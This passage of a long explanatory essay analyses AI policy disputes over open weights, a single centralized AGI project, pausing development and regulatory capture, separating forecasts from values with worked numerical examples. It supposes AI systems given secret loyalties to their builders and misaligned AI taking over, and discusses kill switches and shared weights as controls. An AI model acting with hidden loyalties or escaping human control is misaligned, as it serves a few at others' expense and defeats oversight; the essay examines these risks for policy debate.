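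### Values that remain when forecasts agree

Suppose two people agree about all of this. They expect a restriction to lower the chance of a misuse disaster by 0.2 percentage points and to change nothing else on Ana and Ben's list. With that disaster valued at −10, the benefit is 0.2 × 10, or +2. But the restriction would also certainly prevent people from owning a frontier model, which raises the probability of that loss by 100 percentage points. A value of −0.02 for the loss would therefore cancel the benefit.

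Under the standard gamble, they should oppose the restriction if they would accept more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of takeover to keep that freedom. Someone who would accept 1 in 1,000 opposes it, and someone who would accept only 1 in 100,000 supports it, even though they agree on every forecast. When a restriction has only a small effect on the chance of disaster, even a mild attachment to ownership can determine whether someone supports it.

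Some people want to own a model only for what ownership brings, such as low prices and privacy. We can identify them by asking whether they would still object to closed models if a company guaranteed them cheap, private and unrestricted use of its best model forever. If they wouldn't, their objection rested on a forecast that companies will not offer this. Alexander's remark about serfs suggests that he might still object, because having a kind lord doesn't change a serf's status.

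People who share forecasts can also disagree about whose power is worse. The signers worry about a few technology providers, while the House chairs worry about Beijing. If the chairs would mind equal dependence on a French company just as much, they object to dependence itself. If they would mind it less only because they expect France to behave better, the difference rests on another forecast. They may also value American independence more than other countries' independence, in which case they would disagree with someone who wants every country to be equally free of foreign control.

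Alexander accepts the risk of billion-dollar hacks and a few anthrax deaths to give open weights a chance, and admits that this sounds callous. Someone could share his forecasts of how many people would be hurt and how governments would respond, but think it wrong to impose that risk on people who never consented to it.

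## The dispute over a single central AI project

People argue over how many organizations should build frontier models, as well as who may own them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by late 2026, 2027 or 2028 a few hundred American researchers would move to a secure site to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a government project. AGI is AI that can do essentially any intellectual task as well as a person. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that his premises would also have predicted such projects for other technologies, but those projects never happened.

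The US has no such project so far. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). A new "super intelligence" task force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It has 120 days for its work, and the Commerce Department already reviews top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under a voluntary process (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026). The realistic alternative to centralization is therefore several competing companies under light oversight.

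### One project doing the pre-training

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines whether it would be good to centralize Western AGI development, either by merging all the projects or by shutting down all but the leader. Hadshar and Davidson mostly equate "Western" with American because they expect no serious AGI developer outside the US and China.

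In a later comment, Davidson defined centralization as "there's just one project doing pre-training", the stage in which a model first learns from vast amounts of data. Several companies that each need a regulator's permission for a large training run would not count as centralized under this definition. A commenter on LessWrong thought that rules this strict amount to centralization anyway. Someone who uses the word that way could support "centralization" and still want the same rules as Davidson, who opposes centralization as he defines it.

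### Racing

Companies that compete to build AGI first may neglect safety, and a single project would have no American rival. But regulation might slow the companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, since companies scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

A single project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all American computing power might extend the US lead, which would give the US more room to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks safety work is most valuable. But China might centralize too, and it would be politically hard to stop a project founded to beat China. The net effect depends largely on how much China would speed up in response.

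It also depends on whether one project would be slower than several. John Wentworth, another commenter, expected centralization to slow progress massively. Davidson and Hadshar had treated bureaucracy as a drawback because it could shrink the American lead, but accepted that a delay might also give researchers more time to solve alignment. Two people can expect the same delay and still disagree about whether it makes takeover more or less likely.

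Even without racing, more projects might mean more chances of a fatal mistake. The commenter who questioned the definition compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are misaligned AIs. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI, the chance that at least one does rises to 14% with three projects and 26% with six. Davidson replied that one good project might also save the rest, for example by sharing a solution to alignment or by producing convincing evidence of the danger. The commenter doubted that companies would give away such valuable secrets. Both want to avoid takeover, but they disagree about whether a well-run project could protect everyone from a badly run one. Davidson later became more worried about racing, and guessed that two projects would be better than one or six.

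### Concentration of power

A single project would have more resources than any one of several competing projects, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because there is only one president to deal with. Forethought thinks all this would make a coup easier. For example, the project's leaders could more easily give its AI secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases toward their own interests.

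How much centralizing would add to this danger depends on two forecasts. One is how concentrated power would become without it, since a leading company might pull far ahead of the others. The other is whether checks on a single project would hold. The law could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but a government could later repeal that law, whereas competing companies have to sell to survive.

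Davidson and Hadshar mention an unlikely case in which centralizing would spread power. If several American projects would leave China far behind, but a single project would be slow enough for China to keep up, centralizing would prevent any one country from dominating.

### Information security

Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without its developer's safeguards, and a theft by China would shrink the American lead. One project might be easier to secure than several, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and it might have more employees who could leak secrets. Davidson and Hadshar imagine the government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000 people.

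The commenter with the urn illustrated the opposite view with made-up numbers. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there are three projects, they have to divide their effort, and their chance falls to 33% for each. But their chance of succeeding at least once rises to 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%.

One author replied to a similar objection that several projects don't have to be as secure as one, only secure enough. The author expected that the US government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard. If so, 33% is far too high, and the single project loses most of its advantage.

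### A tentative verdict against centralizing

Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, but guesses that it would probably be bad because it concentrates power. It thinks China would probably race harder in response, so the risk of takeover wouldn't fall much. It also thinks the government could regulate racing among American companies and help them protect their model weights without centralizing.

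These are forecasts, but the conclusion also depends on values. The authors think it unfair for most people to lose their influence, and they expect a future shaped by many different groups to be better than one shaped by a few. They also ask whether we should prefer a world in which the US is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship, a question no forecast could answer.

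The forecast that regulation can limit racing looks weaker in late 2026 than it did in 2024, now that the administration has chosen voluntary reviews. Forethought had listed this as one way its guess could be wrong. But a government that regulates companies badly might also run a central project badly, and Forethought thinks good versions of either arrangement depend on the same competence. It considers the difference between good and bad versions more important than the number of projects. Similarly, *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, includes two very different endings for each of centralized and decentralized development.

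### Two ways for takeover to outweigh concentration

Forethought also accepts that takeover, or the spread of world-ending technology, might matter more than concentration once weighted by probability. It doubts this but hasn't modeled the question. It puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people's estimates.

A third commenter raised an objection about the forecast, which was that their whole argument depends on that low probability, since which humans rule matters only if humans are still in control. The commenter also expressed a value, preferring almost any human group in charge to an accidental and permanent loss of control.

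One author replied that centralizing might not help even if takeover were much more likely. It could worsen the race with China and so raise the risk of takeover, while racing among American companies might be a smaller problem that regulation could handle. The author also questioned the commenter's values, arguing that a human dictatorship wouldn't obviously be better than an AI one and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

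Ana and Ben can test how far the answer depends on each point. Suppose they agree that centralizing would lower the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point by ending the race among American companies. They also expect it to lower the chance of a misuse disaster by 0.5 points, because the weights would be harder to steal, and to raise the chance of permanent concentration by 2 points. China's response might then raise the chance of takeover again. With their earlier values for concentration, −20 for Ana and −90 for Ben, the totals are:

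| Takeover risk added by China's response | Net change in takeover | Ana's total | Ben's total | Total if concentration didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | +65 | −75 | +105 |
| +0.6 | −0.4 | +5 | −135 | +45 |
| +1.5 | +0.5 | −85 | −225 | −45 |

Ana considers takeover five times as bad as concentration, but if she expects a strong Chinese response, she should oppose centralizing because it would make takeover itself more likely. Someone with the same forecast who wouldn't mind a dictatorship at all should oppose it for the same reason.

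If China doesn't respond, Ana and Ben disagree only because of their values, but Ben could come to agree with Ana by changing either his values or his forecast. He might decide that concentration is only a fifth as bad as takeover, which would raise his total to +65. Or he might keep his values but become convinced that takeover is far more likely, so that ending the American race would lower the risk by 5 points instead of 1. His total would then be +325. Someone who tells Ben that takeover "outweighs" concentration could have either change in mind and would need different arguments for each.

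A high risk of takeover doesn't settle the question by itself, because it may also magnify the effect of China's response. If both effects on takeover in the last row were five times as large, the net change would be +2.5 points, and Ana's total would fall to −285.

### Why secrecy might be bad on both counts

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, opposes training AGI in secret because he thinks secrecy makes both loss of control and concentration of power more likely. His argument doesn't depend on which outcome is worse. Outside experts can't find the mistakes in a safety plan they have never seen, and voters and courts can't restrain the owners of a powerful system they don't know exists. If he is right about both effects, Ana, Ben and anyone else who thinks both outcomes are bad should oppose secrecy, unless it has some other large benefit.

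This counts against centralization only if a central project would be more secret than the companies it replaced. Aschenbrenner's project probably would be, because it would operate at a secure site. But a company can also hide its best model, and a central project could publish its safety research while keeping its weights secure.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. A critic in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* worried that the US and China might begin the plan and then switch to a more authoritarian version. The reply was that the same could happen under the alternatives, and that the plan at least gives the public more visibility. Both sides want to avoid authoritarian control but disagree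 about how to do so.

In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, another reader challenged the forecast that openness helps against loss of control. The reader argued that if researchers keep publishing freely, someone will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo agreed that restricting such research would have some benefits, but expected it to make the public worse at assessing AI risks and safety plans. If the reader is right, secrecy about new methods could lower the chance of takeover while still concentrating power, so people would have to decide how bad each outcome is after all.

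### If the first project becomes a world government

Just over a year after the original analysis, William MacAskill and Hadshar considered a more extreme possibility in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). The first project to build AGI has to decide whom the AGI will ultimately obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might soon be able to disarm every other military power and stop anyone else from building superintelligence, which would in effect make its board a world government.

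They think this possibility makes it more desirable for several democratic governments to run the first project together, under a temporary agreement. They add that they aren't arguing for such a project all things considered.

In 2024 Davidson and Hadshar thought that, without centralization, regulation could still prevent one project from dominating, for instance by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. If such rules failed, one company might dominate anyway, or the government might seize it in a hurry. Starting with several companies would then do little to keep power dispersed, and who controlled the winner would matter more.

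MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively favors a project that several governments oversee and that has a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a time. He expects such a project to carry less risk of dictatorship than one run by the US alone. He also expects it to involve less racing than regulated private companies would, but a greater risk that someone abuses concentrated power. People who share every forecast could therefore still disagree about whether such a project concentrates power if they don't say what they are comparing it with. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* describes Forethought's interest in a multi-government project as mainly a search for a safer option than a US-only one.

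Fear of concentrated power can also lead people to want more government control. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI can't be left "in the hands of oligarchs". He may dislike concentrated power as much as Davidson does but expect billionaires to abuse it more than officials would. Nationalizing the companies wouldn't necessarily centralize development, since a government could own several competing projects.

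### Limiting the project's power

Some proposals try to keep the benefits of a single project while reducing the danger of concentration. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development and suggests seven features to make this safer. Davidson and Hadshar discuss a "Pre-Training Project" that would only train and safety-test models. More than five private companies would adapt the models and sell access to them. The project could not charge monopoly prices or use its profits for political lobbying.

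It is hard to know whether such limits would last. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring them once it had enormous power, and says it has seen no plan that comes close to being robust enough.

MacAskill later proposed physical and technical controls to address this. The US would have 52% of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries (six of the nine he suggests). Half of the data centers would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country could shut all of them down with a kill switch. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold one part of the encrypted weights, so that the US could not take the model for itself.

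Forethought warns that sharing control among more governments would add bureaucracy, which could cause the project to fall behind competitors or make mistakes that lead to takeover. More participants could also make the weights harder to protect. A forecast for a limited project should include these effects as well as the reduction in concentration.

Ben could support such a design without changing his values. Suppose China's response would add 0.6 points to the risk of takeover, as in the middle row of the table. The benefits of centralizing are then worth 45. Ben values concentration of power at −90, so he breaks even if the project raises the risk of concentration by 0.5 points. He would support the project if safeguards kept that increase below 0.5 points, instead of 2, without weakening the benefits. If he expected the strong Chinese response in the last row, no limit on the project's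 power would persuade him, because centralizing would still make takeover more likely.

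## The dispute over pausing AI development

People who want a pause usually want to give researchers more time to make AI safe. People who agree on how much safer a pause would make AI could still disagree about whether to have one. If superintelligence would cure most diseases, everyone who dies while the world waits for it loses the chance at a much longer life. How much that loss matters depends on whose lives count. A person-affecting standard judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist, while an impersonal standard counts all the good and bad the choice brings about, including in the lives of people who might otherwise never exist.

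### When a launch raises existing people's life expectancy

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows from the person-affecting standard. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. In his simplest case, the world can launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

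(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The rule depends on forecasts as well as on a value. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would end aging might expect it to add only 20 years, giving people 60 more years instead of 1,400. The threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. At that risk, an immediate launch would raise existing people's life expectancy if survivors could expect 1,400 more years, but lower it if they could expect only 60. The threshold also falls if medicine improves without superintelligence. If people could expect 700 more years without it and 1,400 with it, the threshold would be 50%.

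Failure here means extinction, so a takeover that left people alive would not count. Bostrom therefore thinks the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be even higher than 97%. Someone who thinks life under such a system could be worse than death would set the tolerable chance lower.

The threshold also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the threshold is about 44% under Bostrom's formulas, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to add much value.

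### How long existing people should wait

The world could also launch superintelligence later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that this research lowers the chance of failure by a fixed fraction each year. If the chance is 50% and falls by a twentieth every year, waiting one year lowers it by 2.5 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the expected loss from waiting is only about 1.25 points, and it is worth waiting. If the chance of failure were 20%, a year's wait would lower it by 1 point, but the expected loss would be about 2 points, so it would be better to launch.

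In general, existing people should wait until the chance of failure falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (about 0.07%), and r is the speed of safety progress. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the chance of failure | Launch when it reaches | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 20% |
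|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

The longest waits come when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the longest waits, in the 5% row from about 9 years to about 15. But Bostrom finds that discounting can shorten the wait if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want that better life soon.

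He expects safety research to progress unevenly. Researchers could learn fastest in the first weeks and months after AGI exists, when they can test the actual system, and they would later run out of easy improvements. If so, the best plan for existing people is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. So someone who cares only about existing people might oppose a pause today and support one later.

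### The same forecasts with future people included

Two people with identical forecasts can reach opposite verdicts on a pause. Suppose both think the chance of failure is 50% now and will fall by 5% of its level each year. A 50-year pause would lower it to about 4%. By the impersonal standard, the pause is an excellent choice because it nearly doubles humanity's chance of surviving the launch. But at present death rates, about 71% of the people alive today would die during the wait. The average life expectancy of people alive today would be about 414 years with the pause and 700 with an immediate launch, so someone who judges by their interests could reject the pause.

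Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" is also a source for the impersonal side of this dispute. As Bostrom now summarizes it, the paper showed that even very long delays can be best by an impersonal standard if they lower existential risk. For example, if a good future would last a billion years, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point adds 10 million years to humanity's expected future. A shorter delay that achieves this is worth it, provided nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime.

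The choice of standard changes the best waiting time enormously, even with the same starting risk and the same speed of safety progress:

| What counts | Best wait | Chance of failure at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people's years of life | 9 years | 32% |
| The same, discounted by 3% a year | 15 years | 23% |
| Existing people's years of life, but they give up 10% of them for future generations | 22 years | 16% |
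| All future people, with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes until launch | 64 years | 2% |
| All future people, with a billion-year future and no other dangers | 333 years | About 1 in 50 million |

The last two rows use invented assumptions, and nobody knows whether safety research could keep up this pace for centuries. But they do show that forecasts still matter under the impersonal standard, because a small yearly risk from other causes shortens the best wait from 333 years to 64.

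The third row follows a suggestion by a commenter on the paper to check how much the results depend on caring only about existing people. Adding a modest concern for future generations more than doubles the wait and halves the risk at launch.

### Objections to the person-affecting calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) objects that most people don't have the values the calculation assumes. He thinks they would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000. A survey could test this claim. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. This is a moral constraint that would apply even if a launch raised everyone's life expectancy, so changing the numbers in the calculation would not resolve this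 objection.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of writing a paper that can encourage people to rush, while remaining able to tell critics that he was only exploring one perspective. This accusation is partly a forecast about how policymakers will use the paper, and Häggström has nightmares about them reading it.

The commenter who suggested the 10% sacrifice for future generations also noticed that the 97% rule can't distinguish between two gambles with the same average life expectancy. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies. In the second, 97% of people certainly die so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the first is worse, because it probably leaves nobody to rebuild.

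Bostrom replied that the rule shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to unequal results even when everyone had the same chance. In these replies, he conceded that life expectancy alone can't determine whether the risk is acceptable, which is much of what the commenter was arguing.

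Bostrom also said that he would not defend the person-affecting standard as the correct one. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex ethical view and that it helps to analyze one part at a time. So 97% is the break-even risk only for someone who judges by that standard alone.

### Whether development would restart

A pause that never ended could deprive both existing and future people of superintelligence. In November 2026, two writers disagreed about how likely this is, which is a forecast disagreement.

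The LessWrong author wolajacy thinks a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period in which funding and progress collapse. Wolajacy attributes recent progress to cheaper computing and rapidly growing investment. That investment depends on momentum, and wolajacy cites the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as evidence that investors are easily scared off. Wolajacy argues that it would be hard to bring them back once they left.

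Katja Grace thinks there is little risk of a pause lasting extremely long, because people won't forget about the technology if it is so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

The argument about investment gives more reason to expect a long delay than a permanent one. If computing kept getting cheaper, training runs that now need enormous investment would eventually become affordable. But a long delay would still be a serious loss by the person-affecting standard, because most people alive today might die before it ended.

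Bostrom describes another way a pause could become permanent. Each generation of leaders may postpone the launch again if its members are young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single actor or an international body controlled the timing. A company that uses its lead to work on safety can pause only until a rival catches up, so Grace would be right about that kind of pause even if wolajacy were right about a global ban.

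This forecast matters more to people who think a world without superintelligence would be worse. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of takeover by 5 percentage points, and takeover has a value of −100. If never developing superintelligence has a value of −50, the pause breaks even at a 10% chance of becoming permanent. Someone who sets that value at −5 has little reason to argue with wolajacy about investors, because the pause would break even even if it were certain to be permanent.

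### Whether other companies would follow

In *Against SURA*, Alexander compares two broad plans. Under Plan A, governments agree to a global pause, ideally for decades. Under Plan C, the race continues, and the leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasts. They spend that time doing alignment research with the most advanced AI they have.

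Alexander wants to protect the fallback, Plan C. He attacks a policy he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), under which companies that take the danger seriously would stop at once and their employees would resign, with no plan for what happens if rivals continue.

Irving instead defends a conditional pause, in which a company would move its staff to alignment research and products, and would resume training if its rivals didn't stop too.

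One of the two policies can lower the risk of takeover while the other raises it. Suppose that either kind of pause would lower the chance of takeover by 10 percentage points if everyone followed. If nobody followed, Irving's policy would raise it by 2 points, because the company would lose some of its lead before resuming, and the policy Alexander attacks would raise it by 5, because the company would stay stopped. Irving's policy would then help if the probability of others following is above about 17%, and the other policy would help only if it is above about 33%. At 25%, Irving's policy would help and the other would do harm, so someone with that estimate should agree with both writers.

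They do disagree about how companies behave. Irving doubts that companies would always agree more readily to a conditional pause than to a simple one, because a conditional pause would require them to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about one another. His own version has a similar weakness, since someone has to decide when the rivals have failed to follow.

Others disagree about what happens if rivals don't follow. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, expects trailing companies to catch up and take more risks, because a company can accept delays and extra monitoring only if it has a lead. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though he says this didn't influence his views.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks extreme versions of the policy could hurt Plan C but expects reasonable ones to help it. Mowshowitz also thinks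 building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself. Whether rivals would follow doesn't matter to someone who treats that as an absolute rule.

The best time for a company to pause depends on how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows development. He argues that if the leading company doesn't solve alignment as AI rapidly improves itself, avoiding catastrophe will often require drastic slowing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. A company that stops now may use up its lead too early if Decker is right, but waiting for clearer evidence may leave no time to stop if Jurkovic is right.

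### Whether enforcement requires mass surveillance

A pause agreed by governments also needs enforcement. One common design would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, which governments would enforce by tracking high-performance chips. Some people fear this would lead to much broader surveillance, and Bostrom lists a shift toward totalitarianism among the ways a pause could backfire. But he also describes a limited agreement in which the US and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest AI data centers are idle. That agreement would not require monitoring ordinary people's computers.

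How much surveillance a pause needs depends largely on how much computing power it takes to train dangerous AI, and that could change during the pause. Suppose training takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods halve the number every year. After ten years it would take about 100. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips far more easily than a room with 100. Governments could slow this trend by restricting research on better methods, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they would then have to monitor researchers as well as hardware.

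So a person could reasonably expect a short pause to need little surveillance and a long one to need a lot. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a short pause would lower the chance of takeover by 1 point and raise the chance of permanent concentration by 0.2 points. With their earlier values, both support it, Ana at +96 and Ben at +82. They also agree that a long pause would lower the chance of takeover by 3 points but raise the chance of permanent concentration by 4. Ana supports that too, at +220, but Ben opposes it, at −60. Their disagreement about the long pause comes entirely from their values.

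### The 2026 proposals to slow development

Some proposals would slow development without stopping it. In *AI leaders call for a slowdown*, Foster (2026) reports that Amodei published an essay in September arguing that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace. Amodei followed it with a more detailed proposal on November 30. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes and responds to Amodei's main points for the AI Futures Project.

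Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. This would deliberately slow development, so it counts as a pause in the broad sense, although Amodei doesn't call it one.

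Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. The AI Futures Project's model gives these median delays, all very uncertain:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, which Amodei has promised to try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

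The estimates for the longer period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. Under the same forecasting model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly safety research progresses. If the chance of failure is 50% and falls by 5% of its level each year, a five-month delay lowers it by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 31 points if it falls by 90% a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. He reads Amodei as believing that slowing development within the US could be enough.

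Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research, but only as fast as the US needed to avoid losing. So he, like Amodei, doesn't want China to build superintelligence first. The two seem to differ mainly in their forecasts of how long safety research will take and whether an agreement with China is possible.

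### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics often accuse companies that ask for such rules of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes a wave of online posts that accuse people who warn about AI of, among other things, trying to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston replies that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to keep AI unregulated have promoted much of this criticism. He agrees that well-funded groups also promote the warnings, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.

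Both accusations are about motives. Whether a company is selfish or sincere doesn't determine whether the rule it proposes is good or harmful, so motives are at most a reason to check the company's forecasts more carefully. But the charge also includes a forecast that the rules would leave power in fewer hands.

That forecast is more plausible for some of Amodei's proposals than for others. Risk assessments and outside testing could cost a newcomer nearly as much as an established company. At $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of a $20 billion budget but 10% of a $200 million one. A waiting period is more likely to do the opposite and help rivals catch up, because it would stop the leading companies from using their best models to pull further ahead.

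People who expect the rules to concentrate power still have to weigh that effect against the others. If the rules as a whole lowered the chance of takeover by 0.5 percentage points, Ben would support them unless they raised the chance of permanent concentration of power by more than about 0.56 points. Ana's limit would be 2.5 points.

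## What studies of AI disagreements have found

People in real disputes rarely write down their values and forecasts as Ana and Ben did, so researchers studying disagreements about AI have analyzed interviews, surveyed experts, and had opponents argue with each other for weeks. Most of the disagreements they found were about how the world works and what will happen. But the people they studied were mostly discussing how dangerous AI is, and values affect answers to that question less than views on whether to restrict open weights or pause development.

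### Disagreements in podcast interviews

*Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026), by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, uses language models to analyze the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technology executives. The analysis covers episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except for two that the researchers couldn't obtain.

The models summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke each summary down into conclusions and the premises that supported them. This produced 1,943 conclusions. The premises are of five types:

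| Type | What it states | Example from a guest |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | What leads to what | If some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them |
| Definitional | What a word covers | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science |
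| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Contact with real people is better than contact with AI |

An effect forecast rests on factual, forecast and causal premises, while an outcome value is evaluative.

At each step, two models (DeepSeek and Claude) worked independently, and a third (GPT-4.1) compared their answers with the source and produced the final version. Two doctoral students then checked the arguments extracted from 30 of the summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing that the models had made up. One or both students had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments in output from November 2025. These checks did not cover the later steps, in which the models compared the arguments.

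The researchers compared arguments about existential risk by pairing 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The models classified the two conclusions as inconsistent with each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for premises that contradicted each other and labeled each contradiction by type. A contradiction counts as a root disagreement unless settling another contradiction would resolve it.

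For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks people can manage the risks of AI by improving it step by step, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control forever. The models found seven contradictions between their views, three of which were roots. One root was whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, and four of the other contradictions depended on it. The other two roots were whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether countermeasures that worked for past technologies would work for a danger that allows no second chance.

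### The small share of value disagreements

These are the average shares for the debate about existential risk, in percent:

| Type | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| Forecast | 10.7 | 25.7 |
| Factual | 38.6 | 19.0 |
| Evaluative | 16.6 | 11.1 |
| Definitional | 5.5 | 4.1 |

The guests stated many facts but relatively rarely disagreed about them. Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, and evaluative claims only a ninth.

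In the debate about AI companions, values and definitions together made up about 40% of the roots of disagreement, compared with about 15% for existential risk. Causal claims were still the largest source, at 42.3%. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, argued that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questioned whether a benefit that comes from an artificial partner is the good that people want from a relationship, but he didn't dispute her measurements. This debate included only 65 optimistic or pessimistic conclusions, and the researchers couldn't rule out that values and definitions were overrepresented by chance.

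### Why the count may understate values

People often leave their values unstated. The models classed 42.5% of evaluative premises as implicit, compared with about 9% of factual premises and 5% of forecasts. They inferred the missing premises by assuming that each speaker meant their argument to be coherent. This method can show that a speaker considers extinction bad, but not how bad relative to a permanent dictatorship or a long delay in curing diseases, if the speaker never compared them. Ana and Ben might therefore seem to agree about permanent concentration of power, since both think it is bad.

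The evaluative category also includes judgments that have little to do with outcomes. For example, it includes the investor Marc Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, which is a standard for evidence. So the 11.1% may include some disagreements that aren't about how to value outcomes.

A count of disagreements also doesn't show how much each one matters. Ana and Ben differ over three forecasts and one value, so a count would classify their dispute as 75% about forecasts. But Ana would change sides if she adopted Ben's value for concentration and kept all her forecasts.

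### Two months of argument between opponents

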